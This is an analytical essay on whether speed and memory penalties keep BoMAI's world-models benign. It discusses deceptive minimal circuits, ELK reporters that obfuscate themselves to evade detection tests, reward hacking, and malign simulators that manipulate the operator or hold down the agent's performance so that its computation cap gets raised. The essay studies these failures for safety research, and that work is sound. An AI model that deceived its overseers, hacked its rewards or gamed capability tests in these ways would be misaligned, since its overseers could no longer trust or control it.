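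Wei Dai thought of a case where a shortage of computation creates the problem. Evolution gave humans shortcuts, such as a taste for rich food and a desire for friends, because calculating how to maximise their reproductive fitness would have taken too much thought. The smallest circuit that did as well as humans would probably follow similar shortcuts, and would keep following them in environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and limited his conjecture to agents that perform well as a means to some later end, such as malign simulators. A low cap on a world-model's computation time might still favour crude substitutes for the real reward.

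Another commenter described a circuit that has to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The circuit must contain something like the opponent, who might play differently in the early games to mislead whoever is watching. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude problems that already contain agents. BoMAI can't exclude them, because predicting the operator's rewards means predicting a person.

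Misbehaviour might also require no extra computation time. A program that looks for a short route through several cities, and stops at the first one that is good enough, can examine the routes in any order. If it starts with those that visit a particular city first, it will sometimes return one of them without taking any extra steps. An approximate world-model might have similar freedom, since it has to make some errors and could make ones that favour particular plans.

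### A task that rewards learning to learn

Evan Hubinger took up Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), where he argues that the smallest circuit can be dangerous if its task requires it to learn. Suppose each problem consists of some labelled pictures and a new picture to classify. With enough varied problems, the smallest circuit may be one that trains a model on the labelled pictures and then runs it. The model may be neither small nor fast, because the search that needs the smallest circuit might be one that looks for simple models. If simple models tend to be deceptive, the circuit will sometimes find and run a deceptive one.

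The formal argument turns many tasks into one. Each task T has its own states, actions, rules for moving between states, and rewards. V_T(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect in T. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over N tasks is at least some threshold B, and suppose that it runs a deceptive model in one of them, T_bad. Hubinger constructs a combined task T\* as follows:

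- The states of T\* are the states of all N tasks, with labels that keep them separate.
- T\* begins by choosing one of the tasks at random, each with probability 1/N, and then a starting state from that task.
- From then on, the actions, rules and rewards are those of the chosen task, and there is no way to move to another.

The expected reward in the combined task is therefore

V_T\*(π) = (1/N) · Σ V_T(π)

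If a circuit's expected performance is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three separate tasks, its expected performance on the combined task T\* is their average, 0.8. A circuit therefore reaches the threshold B in T\* exactly when its average over the separate tasks reaches B, so π_learn is again the smallest circuit that reaches the threshold. T\* includes the states of T_bad, where π_learn runs a deceptive model, so T\* is a single task whose smallest adequate circuit is deceptive.

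The construction is correct but proves little. A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property, and that it doesn't need the circuit to search for anything. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks misbehaves in one of them, the smallest circuit for a single larger task also misbehaves. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but thought the story about learning made its assumptions plausible. The argument therefore depends on whether the smallest circuit for a task ever works by learning, and on whether that learning would produce something deceptive.

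Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would use learning. People use machine learning because they can't write the right program directly, but the smallest circuit could have the right answers built in. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm doesn't. If the table takes 1,000 gates per problem and a learning algorithm takes a million in total, the table is larger once there are more than 1,000 problems. The commenter then suggested that good built-in rules of thumb might still take fewer gates than either.

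The answer could differ if one counts steps, as BoMAI does. A program can find one entry among a million with about 20 yes-or-no tests, and one among a billion with about 30. The balance between tables and learning then depends on β, so Hubinger's conclusion about circuits doesn't automatically apply.

BoMAI also has the advantage of counting the steps that a world-model actually takes, including those of any inner model it has found and is running, so a slow inner model makes the whole world-model slower. A circuit's gates are all there whether or not the model it finds needs them, so a deceptive model can use spare gates on easy problems without making the circuit larger. Counting steps doesn't guarantee that the inner search will choose a fast model, because a more careful search might take more steps than it saves.

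Selecting a fast program doesn't guarantee that the program will prefer speed when it selects programs of its own. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding". Christiano later found the argument reasonably convincing, but saw a possible way around it. If a safe search method existed and reduced performance only slightly, human evaluators who understood its advantages could give better ratings to models that used it internally. He considered it totally unclear whether this would work. In BoMAI, the operator never sees the inside of a world-model, so the operator couldn't reward it for searching safely.

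An exact simulation of the world does not need to search for models, because it already contains the rules. The forwarding problem is more relevant to the approximate models that a low cap on computation time allows. For instance, a program without enough time to simulate an operator in detail might have to learn the operator's habits as it runs.

### Speed penalties in training

The hope that a speed prior will prevent deception in neural networks depends on the argument that a program with hidden goals has to do extra work, such as checking whether training is over. This work is extra partly by definition, because the argument counts computation as misbehaviour only if it doesn't help performance.

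It is still an open question whether some honest program does everything the deceptive one does except misbehave. Defenders of the argument hope that the range of possible programs is wide enough to include one. The agent that worried Dai and Christiano is a difficult case because it invents better prediction methods to gain influence. Its planning improves its predictions, so much of that planning isn't misbehaviour under this definition.

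A speed penalty would also have no effect on an ordinary network, which has a fixed number of layers and does roughly the same arithmetic on every input. A hidden aim might take up some of the network's capacity, but it wouldn't make the network slower. Designers could make speed matter by letting a network run repeatedly on the same input and penalising extra runs, or by attaching outputs to its earlier layers and rewarding early answers. A program that is already deceptive might defeat the early-answer scheme by putting off some essential part of the task, which would give it more computation time.

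A more detailed version of the argument combines speed with simplicity and compares three programs. An honest program stores the objective people intend and pursues it. A slow deceiver stores only a very simple aim of its own, and in each episode it works out what people want so that training will select it. A fast deceiver stores both objectives and checks whether it is still in training. In an invented example, all three programs share 10,000 bits of code and spend 10,000 steps per episode on the task itself.

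| Program | Additional bits | Additional steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 for the intended objective | 10 to consult it |
| Slow deceiver | 150 for its own aim and a link to the task | 820 to connect the two, work out what people want and plan for later |
| Fast deceiver | 1,250 for both objectives and the check | 15 to consult the objective and make the check |

The fast deceiver is longer than the honest program and only five steps slower. The slow deceiver is 850 bits shorter but 810 steps slower, so the honest program wins only if the penalty per step exceeds about 1.05 bits, which under BoMAI's penalty means a β below about 0.48. The comparison's author thinks that, at most reasonable exchange rates between bits and steps, storing a useful fact adds less to the total penalty than working it out again every time.

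That assumption is much weaker for a world-model with a memory. BoMAI's machines keep their tapes from one episode to the next, so a slow deceiver could use the slack to work out what people want once, then store the result. Suppose it then needs only 30 additional steps per episode instead of 820. It is still 850 bits shorter than the honest program but only 20 steps slower, so the penalty would have to exceed 42 bits per step to favour the honest program. A network that starts afresh on every input can't save work this way, although training might store the same conclusions in its weights.

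In the comments, one critic objected that the comparison treats an optimiser as a part that can be given any goal, and that gradient descent is unlikely to find such a part. The author answered that a goal made of many rules of thumb would take up more space, which would increase the extra space needed for a second goal. The critic also described an agent that learns to guard diamonds from people who judge it by camera, and eventually fools the cameras. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this agent, because it has no second aim to hide. ν† is similar in that it has learned to predict the wrong thing and does no scheming.

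Another commenter thought a capable optimiser would work out what people want as part of its normal planning, which would take almost no extra time. The author replied that an honest program could then save space in the same way, by working out the objective instead of storing it. The commenter eventually accepted that the deceiver would be either slower or more complex, which seems right if the honest program can use all the same shortcuts. But the difference in time could be only a few steps, which wouldn't give Cohen the constant factor κ he needs.

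Gradient descent changes one program little by little, so a network might acquire a bad goal early in training and keep it, even if the finished program is neither the fastest nor the simplest available. BoMAI compares all its models at once, so how it arrived at a model doesn't matter.

### When the honest answer takes longer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, studied a case in which the honest program may be the slower one. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a predictor forecasts what cameras will show in a room containing a diamond. A second program, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer people's questions. People want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. They may instead get a human simulator, which, as *Prizes for ELK proposals*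 explains, translates only the observations and then reasons about them as a human would. If nobody has fooled the cameras in the training examples, both reporters answer every question correctly.

Whether penalising computation time favours the translator over the human simulator can depend on the predictor's size. The human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning to answer even a simple question, while the translator might only have to look up the answer, which can be harder to find in a larger predictor. Suppose simulating the person always takes a billion steps, and the translator has to examine one in every thousand of the predictor's variables, at one step each. With 10¹⁰ variables, the translator takes ten million steps and is 100 times faster. With 10¹³ variables, it takes ten billion steps and is ten times slower.

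ARC doesn't consider this decisive. A human simulator that reasons as well as it can may also need more time on harder problems, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. The training examples would have to include problems hard enough for this difference to matter. Deciphering an encrypted message might be too hard for both reporters, and so favour neither. ARC couldn't rule out a set of examples that gave the translator a large, lasting advantage, and left this for further research.

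ARC also considered penalizing the reporter for the predictor's computation as well as its own. A human simulator may have to wait until the predictor has computed the whole video to work out what a person will believe, whereas a translator can stop once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The report's counterexample is a skilled robber who first makes the cameras show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the cameras, it is clear what people will believe, but not yet whether he will take the diamond. A reporter that stops as soon as it is certain either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is safe can therefore answer sooner than an honest one.

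Another proposal is to compare the reporter's answers in many related situations. A dishonest reporter would then have to invent consistent answers, which might take more computation than telling the truth. ARC suspects that the reporter could still cheat using little computation, but describes its argument for this as far from watertight.

Disguising the cheating might not take much computation either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to detect a human simulator by testing whether the reporter is useful for predicting people. An obfuscated simulator could evade these tests by making its outputs unhelpful for such predictions. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, an obfuscated simulator would also be simpler and faster than the translator.

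BoMAI's benign model has a simpler task than ARC's translator, because it only has to read off the number that the operator types. But if a designer wanted a world-model to predict something people can't observe, such as whether a piece of advice is actually good, the benign model might need more computation than a model that predicts what people will think of the advice. In that case κ could be below 1.

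### Hidden agents with nothing useful to do

Cohen has since defended a related conclusion without relying on computation time. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter discuss networks that learn to predict what a human would do. One worry is that such a network might contain a deceptive agent that helps it imitate people well during training and takes control later.

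Cohen and Hutter answer that the network must also contain something that predicts human behaviour, since it imitates humans accurately. During training, the agent's only effect is to approve these predictions. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, and any common preference for simplicity should favour the constant over the agent. Gradient descent should also put the agent's part of the network to better use, for example by making it look for exceptions. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, and that it gets more complicated if the agent and the predictor share parameters.

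This argument is close to Christiano's intuition about circuits, and part of it applies to BoMAI. If the predictor works without the agent, BoMAI's list also includes the same program with a constant "yes" in place of the agent, which should be shorter and at least as fast. Cohen and Hutter's point about gradual erosion doesn't apply, because BoMAI never edits its programs. Their argument also doesn't cover an agent that has to invent the prediction method, since removing that agent would also remove the method.

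Cohen and Hutter also reject Christiano's argument about simulated civilisations, this time on grounds of complexity. They think it is simpler to suppose that the data come from a random important and exploitable world, without any beings to choose it. The beings would also have to specify where in that world the data come from, so they don't shorten that part of the description. This is a good reply if "important and exploitable world" has a short description. If the shortest way to specify such worlds is to describe beings who look for them, Dai's earlier point about short programs that invent long ones still applies.

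### Evidence from trained networks

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that directly measures how much computation a hidden aim takes in a trained network. The closest results concern reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers intended. Reward hacking doesn't require a hidden aim, but these results show whether cheating tends to take more or less work.

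Cheating is often a way to avoid work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language models that use tools on chains of connected tasks. Models rarely cheated on chains of one or two tasks. They cheated somewhat more as the chains grew to four tasks and much more at five, after which the rate levelled off or fell slightly. The increase was steeper for models whose later training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning on reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat in any of the four families of tasks. The paper attributes the increase to models no longer checking their work on longer chains, which makes shortcuts more attractive. A penalty on computation would probably encourage this kind of cheating.

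Other systems cheat by using more computation. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, whose reward depended partly on the length of its reasoning. After enough training, the model began to repeat itself on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. In a comparison of two training runs, penalising repetition shortened the reasoning and improved performance on other tests. This is some evidence for speed penalties, but it comes from a single comparison, and the reward had encouraged the repetition in the first place.

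A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same problem more broadly. Systems that score answers often reward length as if it were thoroughness, so models learn to write longer answers that are no better. Some reasoning models produce "stalling tokens", which look like careful thought but mainly keep the score up. Whether cheating takes more computation therefore depends on what earns the reward. These results are poor evidence about malign world-models, because BoMAI gives more weight to world-models that predict accurately, and padding doesn't improve accuracy.

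It may not be possible to separate the computation used for deception from the rest of a model's computation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares some forms of deception to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program need not contain a representation of discovered attacks, because its ordinary search may find each one separately. The paper describes this exact mechanism as not very plausible for language models. But if deception can arise in a similar way, there may be no extra computation to measure or remove.

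A more direct experiment would be to train networks with and without a planted hidden aim on the same task, and find the smallest network of each kind that reached a given accuracy. Since ordinary networks run for a fixed amount of time, this would measure the extra capacity the aim required rather than the extra time. Using networks whose running time could vary would allow a comparison of time as well. The result would still apply only to the aims the researchers had planted, while κ has to hold for the fastest malign program on BoMAI's list.

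## Raising the computation limit step by step

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai asked whether any β would make BoMAI both safe and intelligent enough to explain how to build a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions. He expected BoMAI to be useless at a very low β and to get smarter as β rose, until it became unsafe. He also asked how a designer could tell how smart it would be just before that point, since trial and error wouldn't be safe. Cohen replied, "Fine tuning from both sides isn't safe. Approach from below." Dai thought this was obvious but not enough. A designer who doesn't know how wide the safe and useful range is can raise β past it in a single step.

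### How easy it is to miss the range

A rough calculation supports Dai. Suppose a benign model that is good enough for the job takes T steps per episode, and each step lowers its prior weight by b bits. It gains a bits per episode on a crude rival that takes almost no time, so after N episodes it has overtaken the rival if N · a exceeds T · b. As before, it outranks a malign counterpart that is d bits shorter only if T · b exceeds d / (κ − 1). Both conditions hold when

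d / (κ − 1) < T · b < N · a

Suppose κ is 1.5, the malign model is 1,000 bits shorter than the benign one, the gain is one bit per episode, and there are 10,000 episodes. The benign model's total penalty then has to be between 2,000 and 10,000 bits. The corresponding range for β depends on how many steps the model needs.

| Steps the benign model needs | β must be above (to be useful) | β must be below (to be safe) |
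|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.002 | 0.28 |
| 11,000 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 110,000 | 0.94 | 0.987 |

The three ranges don't overlap. A designer who expects the model to need 11,000 steps might choose a β of 0.6, and if 1,100 steps turn out to be enough, the malign counterpart will outrank the benign model. More data lowers the figures in the middle column, because the agent can overcome a harsher penalty, but doesn't change those in the right column. No β works before the 2,000th episode.

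### Cohen's proposal

Cohen proposed a schedule that doesn't require the designer to know T in advance. The designer first sets β to a safe value and gathers observations until human-level AI seems possible with that much data. The designer then limits computation to s steps per episode, starting with s = 1, raises s every episode, and stops when the agent reaches human-level performance. Given his assumption about κ, Cohen thought it should be safe to multiply s each time by some α greater than 1 and not too close to 1. He added that the design space was large.

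He gave no rule for deciding when the data are sufficient. They are probably gathered first so that the agent can judge new models quickly. Bayes' rule can't bring back an excluded model, so the designer has to recalculate the weights from the original prior and the whole history whenever s changes. A newly allowed model then immediately gets credit for every recorded episode it would have predicted well.

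Multiplying the limit also saves a great deal of time. If s rose by one step per episode, reaching a million steps would take a million episodes, or 114 years at one episode per hour. If s rose by 20 per cent each time, it would take 76 episodes. (The designer would have to keep the fractions. Rounding 1.2 down to 1 would leave the limit at 1 forever.)

### A floor or a cap

In a comment, Cohen proposed excluding world-models that use "less than" s steps. Read literally, this makes s a minimum, so raising it removes the agent's fastest and crudest models first. But "approach from below" and the factor α make more sense if s is a maximum, so that the agent starts with almost no models and gains slower ones as s rises. Cohen didn't work out either version, so the following analysis of both is a reconstruction.

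A safe β may keep BoMAI using crude models for a very long time. A floor would at least make it stop using them.

A rising floor excludes a benign model before its malign counterpart, because the benign model is faster. Suppose κ is 1.5 and a benign model that takes 1,100 steps per episode is just good enough for human-level performance. Its malign counterpart takes 1,650. With an α of 1.2, the floor eventually rises from 1,021 to 1,225, then to 1,470 and 1,764. At 1,225 and 1,470, it excludes the benign model and leaves the malign one. A smaller α doesn't help. However slowly the floor rises to s, it leaves any malign model that takes between s and κs steps and excludes its benign counterpart.

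In practice the benign program might remain eligible by running an idle loop until it had used enough steps, which would add little to its length. In BoMAI it wouldn't need the loop. A floor on the allowance ℓ removes the copies with small allowances and keeps the same machines with larger ones, which in effect exempts the first s steps from the penalty. With a floor of 1,400, the benign model is penalized for 1,400 steps and the malign one for 1,650, so the gap shrinks from 550 steps to 250. With a floor of 1,650, the gap disappears and the shorter program ranks first. The agent becomes useful sooner because crude models also lose their advantage, but the floor achieves this by cancelling the penalty that was supposed to keep the agent safe.

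One argument still favours the floor. Of two programs that take 1,650 steps, a benign one can spend them all simulating the world, while a malign one with a κ of 1.5 has a simulation worth only 1,100 steps. The benign program should predict better if extra computation still improves predictions at that level. But this argument doesn't depend on the size of α, and Cohen introduced his constant-factor assumption to justify α. Earlier in the thread, he also suggested considering only models that use at most k steps. He probably meant a cap and wrote the inequality the wrong way round.

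### How fast a cap can rise

Suppose the designer has just raised the cap from s/α to s. Any malign model that fits under the new cap takes at most s steps, so its benign counterpart takes at most s/κ. If α ≤ κ, then s/κ ≤ s/α, so the counterpart already fit under the previous cap. The designer raised that cap only because the agent was still below human level. So every malign model under the new cap uses a simulation that the agent could already have used, and that was not good enough to bring the agent to human level.

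The condition is therefore α ≤ κ. In the example, the cap should stop somewhere from 1,100 steps up to, but not including, 1,650.

| Growth factor α | Cap at which the schedule stops | Does it exclude the malign model? | Increases needed to reach a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.025 | 1,111 | Yes | 560 |
| 1.1 | 1,156 | Yes | 145 |
| 1.2 | 1,225 | Yes | 76 |
| 1.5 | 1,478 | Yes | 35 |
| 2 | 2,048 | No | 20 |

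A designer who doubles the cap each time might still be lucky. If the benign model needed 1,500 steps, the malign one would need 2,250, and a cap of 2,048 would separate them. The schedule overshoots only when the benign model needs between 1,024 and about 1,365 steps, or falls in the corresponding part of some other doubling. If every position within a doubling is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance of overshooting is

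1 − ln κ / ln α

which is roughly two in five for a κ of 1.5 and an α of 2. Nobody would want to rely on those odds.

Larger targets don't require many more increases. A cap of 10^15 steps takes 190 increases at an α of 1.2, and 1,399 at 1.025. A κ very close to 1 is a bigger problem. With Cohen and colleagues' cautious figure for how much work ν† can reuse, κ came to 1.025 for a detailed model and 1.0005 for a crude one. At an α of 1.0005, reaching a million steps takes 27,638 increases. The designer could change α, but might need the smallest α near the start, where the models are crudest.

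The cap also has to limit the same quantity that κ compares, which in Cohen's assumption is average computation time. For example, the benign model might average 1,100 steps but need 2,000 in its busiest episodes, while the malign model averages 1,650 and never takes more than 2,100, because it does its extra work when little else is happening. A strict cap on each episode has to reach 2,000 before the benign model can run reliably. With an α of 1.2, the first cap above that is 2,116, which admits both models. The malign model's average is 1.5 times the benign model's, but its peak is only 1.05 times as high. A cap on the average would separate the two models, though it would bring back the problem of saved steps.

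### Waiting long enough at each level

The argument for α ≤ κ assumes that if a good enough model fits under the cap, the agent will use it before the designer raises the cap. Cohen's version allows only one episode per level. The recorded data help, but they come largely from the mentor's episodes and may contain little about situations that only the agent's own plans produce.

If β stays at its original value, a newly allowed model needs longer to catch up with the old leader as the cap rises. When the cap goes from 1,021 to 1,225, the new model may use 204 more steps than the old leader, which puts it about 31 bits behind if β is 0.9. When the cap goes from 1,000,000 to 1,200,000, it may be about 30,400 bits behind. If the new model gains one bit per episode and recorded data doesn't narrow the gap, it needs 31 episodes to catch up in the first case and about three and a half years of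 hourly episodes in the second.

If the designer doesn't wait, the agent seems to need more computation when it only needs more evidence. The cap can then rise past 1,650 steps before the 1,100-step model has ever led. After that, only the speed penalty separates that model from its malign counterpart, and the designer introduced the schedule because the right penalty is hard to choose.

The designer could relax β as the cap rises, so that a model near the cap always loses about the same number of bits. That would keep the waits short. But it would also weaken the penalty on cruder malign models from earlier levels, which still fit under the cap.

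Someone who could inspect BoMAI's posterior weights would see this problem coming, because a slower model's weight would be rising steadily toward the highest-weighted model's. The agent's performance might give no warning, because BoMAI plans only with the highest-weighted model. Its rewards can stay flat while a better model gains weight, then improve suddenly when that model becomes the highest-weighted. Flat rewards are therefore weak evidence that the agent won't improve further at a given computation limit, but a designer whose practical learning system has no list of weights to inspect might have little other evidence.

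### Recognising human-level performance

Cohen and colleagues define human-level intelligence by comparing the agent's reward with the mentor's, so the designer can test for it by comparing average rewards in the agent's episodes and the mentor's. Their theorem does not guarantee that the agent will pass this test, because the theorem does not hold if the computation limit excludes the true environment.

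If the designer stops raising the cap too early, the agent is mediocre, but the designer can collect more data and continue. Stopping too late is worse because a dangerous model may already control the agent. It therefore makes sense to raise the cap only when the agent is clearly worse than the mentor, and to stop when in doubt.

Suppose the average reward in an episode varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the designer wants to detect a shortfall of 0.05. With about 200 episodes of each kind, a standard one-sided test detects it 80 per cent of the time. An agent that is exactly as good as the mentor fails the test by chance 5 per cent of the time.

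A smaller α leaves room for such failures. With a κ of 1.5 and an α of 1.2, the designer can miss the right level once and still be safe at the next, because 1.2² is 1.44. An α of 1.1 allows three misses and an α of 1.05 allows seven. Overshooting at an α of 1.2 takes two misses in a row, which would have a probability of 0.25 per cent if the misses were independent. They probably aren't, because an operator who dislikes the agent's style may mark it down at every level, causing every test to fail.

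The test also requires the mentor to keep taking episodes, even though BoMAI calls on him less and less. Cohen and colleagues point out that people could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the agent, but they would lose any guarantee that it would improve further. If they dismissed him while the cap was still rising, the designer would also have no recent mentor episodes to compare with the agent's.

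An agent can get high reward without being skilled at its task. One commenter in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that BoMAI will never solve a problem that is harder than hacking its operator, because hacking would be an easier way to get the reward. If so, the agent might pass the test early by manipulating people. Cohen expected hacking the operator to be hard compared with other tasks. In case it wasn't, he suggested adding a second person who would watch the operator and could end the episode, but do nothing else. This person might catch obvious manipulation such as hypnosis. Dai was more worried about answers that seem extremely insightful, or a world view that persuades the operator to be generous, and an observer might see nothing wrong with either.

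A malign model could also try to keep the agent's performance low, so that the designer raises the cap and admits slower malign models. It could do this by predicting poor rewards for good actions, which the agent would then avoid, leaving the predictions untested. But the mentor sometimes takes good actions, and a model that predicts his rewards badly loses weight. With enough mentor episodes, a malign model probably can't hold the agent far below the mentor's level. This protection disappears if the designer is waiting for better than human performance, because the mentor never takes the actions that would show the model's predictions to be wrong.

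### Malign models with poor simulations

Even when α ≤ κ, the cap allows malign models whose benign counterparts were below human level. The schedule is safe only if these malign models do no serious harm.

The failure of their faster counterparts limits how well malign simulators can predict, but not how well they can do other things. Suppose a malign simulator spends 200 steps on a crude picture of the world and 1,000 on its own plans. It takes six times as many steps as its counterpart, so it easily satisfies Cohen's assumption, and it fits under a cap of 1,225 steps. The designer knows that 200 steps of prediction aren't enough for human-level performance, but can't infer from this what the simulated agents can do with the other 1,000, such as working out how to persuade a tired operator.

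The malign simulator would have to rank first before it could have any influence. It would compete with benign models that can spend up to 1,225 steps on prediction, and if these predict even slightly better, they will eventually overtake it. This defence works fairly well when each level lasts long enough, but it fails where extra computation doesn't improve predictions. If every simulation between 200 and 1,225 steps is about equally accurate, the malign simulator predicts as well as any benign model under the cap, and only its length and the speed penalty affect its rank. A designer who sets a cap therefore still needs a β that works on crude models.

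An agent that planned with a crude version of ν† might try and fail to get its stored rewards overwritten. The designer could detect this by keeping a separate record of what the operator typed and comparing it with the stored rewards. The agents inside a malign simulator could instead predict honestly and wait. But a rising cap gives them a reason to hurry, since a better model will probably replace theirs within a few levels. They might act early, when they are least capable, and give the designer a useful warning. This is speculative, and the warning would help only if the early attempt failed.

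Each new level is also another chance for something to go wrong. Dai made a similar point about Cohen's plan to deal with manipulation by adjusting the room and trying again. Repeated attempts make useful answers more likely, but also catastrophic manipulation. If each level carried a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster, the total risk would be about 7 per cent over 76 levels and about 43 per cent over 560. The early levels are surely much safer than that, since a model that can't read the agent's actions can hardly help it do damage. Still, a very small α isn't automatically the cautious choice, especially if the last few levels before human-level performance are the dangerous ones.

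### When κ is lower than expected

The designer chooses α before seeing any malign model, so the schedule depends on a lower bound for κ. If the true value of κ in the example is 1.1, the malign model takes 1,210 steps. The schedule with an α of 1.2 still stops at 1,225 steps, but both models now fit under that cap.

The agent's behaviour wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the two models match on every past reward and the agent reaches human level at the same cap whichever one ranks first. If β is small enough, the benign model will still rank first, but the designer can't confirm this from the rewards.

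The designer could reduce the risk by lowering the cap again after stopping. Suppose the agent performs just as well with a cap of 1,150 but gets worse at 1,090. The benign model then needs between 1,090 and 1,150 steps, and a final cap of 1,150 excludes the malign model, which needs 1,210. But the agent would already have run with at least one cap high enough to allow the malign model, which Cohen's advice to approach only from below was meant to prevent.

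A safer variation would use recorded data for most of the increases in the cap. At each cap, the designer could find the leading model and test its predictions on episodes that weren't used to find it, without letting the agent act. A malign model can do little harm while nobody acts on its predictions, provided the computer running it is secure. The designer would learn roughly how much computation accurate prediction requires, and could start the live schedule just below that amount, with a small α and many episodes at each cap. In the example, with an α of 1.025, raising the cap from 900 steps to 1,100 takes nine increases, compared with 284 from the beginning.

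Recorded episodes can't fully replace the live test. They show how well a model predicts what the mentor did, but the agent's performance also depends on predictions about plans that nobody has tried. They also can't establish κ, since the malign and benign models get the same score on them.

### Stopping at human level

Cohen's stopping point doesn't fully answer Dai's question. No human can yet explain how to build the unrestricted safe AI that Dai had in mind, and an agent that only just matches its mentor probably couldn't either. Cohen expected BoMAI to be far better than people at using the same observations, but his schedule stops raising the computation limit as soon as BoMAI is as good as they are. The agent can still improve after that as it keeps learning which of the allowed models is best, but only with simulations that fit within the final limit.

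The designer could set a higher target and apply the same reasoning. With α ≤ κ, every malign model under the cap would have a counterpart that fell short of the new target. But this becomes less reassuring as the target rises. If the target is to outperform the best human researchers, a malign model can fall short of it and still understand people and machines well enough to be extremely dangerous. The argument about crude models supports safety only while models that fall short of the target are also too weak to do much harm.

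People might also not stop raising the limit. Another commenter in the thread expected the system's owners to have a strong incentive to disable its safety measures. Cohen replied that they wouldn't do so if they believed the alternative was the end of humanity, and that running BoMAI wouldn't add to whatever pressure already existed. Raising the limit step by step might add to it, because the owner would have an agent that had improved after many of the previous increases, an easy way to raise the limit again, and no visible sign that the next increase was different. Setting a maximum in advance would help, particularly if the person who can change it isn't the person who benefits from a more capable agent. The schedule needs a maximum anyway, because the agent might never pass the test, for instance if the operator's rewards were mostly arbitrary or the agent had too little data. A designer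 who followed Cohen's instructions exactly would then keep raising the limit indefinitely.

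## Limiting memory instead of time

In the version of BoMAI published in 2020 at AAAI, an AI conference, Cohen and colleagues penalise the memory that a world-model uses during an episode instead of its computation time. They don't say why they made the change, but it simplifies the argument considerably. The operator no longer has to forget any episodes, and one assumption replaces the three in the 2019 proof.

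### A machine that can freeze the outside world

The agent can't affect the outside world until the episode is over, so a world-model can stop simulating that world when the door closes and bring it up to date after the operator leaves. Cohen and colleagues designed a Turing machine on which this method uses the least memory.

The machine has two working tapes, one with ℓ cells and one of unlimited length. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1. The machine also reads the agent's actions from one tape, reads random bits from another, and writes its predictions on an output tape. It can only move forwards on these three, so they can't serve as extra memory. It works in two phases:

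- **Between episodes**, the machine can use the unlimited tape for as long as it needs. It can work out what the operator does outside, update the rest of the world, and copy the state of the room onto the ℓ cells. It can't output anything.
- **During an episode**, the head of the unlimited tape can't move. The machine reads each action and has to predict the observation and reward using the ℓ cells. When it tries to move past the episode's last action, this phase ends.

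A model's prior weight is now proportional to β^ℓ, so β penalises cells instead of steps.

Suppose a description of the room takes 1,000 cells and a description of the outside world takes a million. During an episode, ν\* needs only the 1,000 cells for the room. ν† predicts a year ahead before it outputs a reward, so it must also simulate the outside world during the episode, for a total of 1,001,000 cells. This difference doesn't depend on errors in ν†'s predictions, so the design no longer needs the amnesia draw.

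The true environment still has positive prior weight. The room has finitely many possible states, so some finite ℓ is enough to simulate it, and the unlimited tape has space for everything else. The theorems about exploration and human-level reward therefore still apply.

### One assumption and a short proof

The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for a small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ, the true environment. Cohen and colleagues call a model ε-accurate after a given episode if its probability for any future event is within ε of the true probability, assuming the agent follows its actual policy. Such a model may still be badly wrong about plans the agent never carries out. Any accurate model has to simulate the room, and Cohen and colleagues expect that simulating outside events too will take extra memory.

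The proof first shows that a small β probably keeps models that use more memory than μ from leading. These models can be combined into a single model whose predictions are the weighted average of theirs. If any one of them leads, the combined model has at least as much weight as μ. A small β makes the combined model start with much less weight than μ, so to catch up it has to give the actual history a much higher probability than μ does. Because μ is the true model, this can happen only by luck. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching $100. In the same way, a combined model that starts with a hundredth of μ's weight has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever catching up.

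Hutter had already proved that, with probability 1, the leading model eventually becomes ε-accurate. Suppose it then also uses no more memory than μ. Under the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ, so the leading model must be benign.

The 2019 theorem held with probability 1 for every small enough β. The new one leaves some chance of failure for any particular β, though this chance tends to zero as β does, because early luck can have a permanent effect. Suppose a model that uses too much memory assigns probability 0.6 to a reward of 1 in each of 100 episodes, when the true probability is 0.5, and matches μ's predictions from then on. If 65 of the 100 rewards are 1, the model's weight rises about 57-fold relative to μ's, and no later evidence reverses this.

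The gambling argument gives slightly more than the proof requires, because it limits the chance that a model with too much memory *ever* leads. The memory penalty can therefore work from the first episode. But the leading model takes time to become accurate, and the assumption doesn't cover it until then.

### How small β has to be

Cohen and colleagues don't calculate a value for β, but their proof implies one. Let p be the share of the prior that goes to the true model's program before the memory penalty. If μ uses ℓ cells, adding up the weights of all models with more than ℓ cells gives

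chance of failure ≤ β / ((1 − β) · p)

If the program takes 1,000 bits to specify, p is 2^−1000. To keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent, β has to be below about 2^−1007, so each cell of memory a model uses lowers its weight by a factor of about 2^1007. The requirement is this strict because the assumption is only that a malign model uses more memory than μ, possibly by only a single cell.

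If a designer knew that every accurate malign model needed at least g extra cells, they could replace the β in the numerator with β^g. The table shows the effect for a true model that uses 1,000 cells.

| Extra cells a malign model needs | Penalty per cell | Total penalty on the true model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,007 bits | 1,007,000 bits |
| 100 | 10.1 bits | 10,100 bits |
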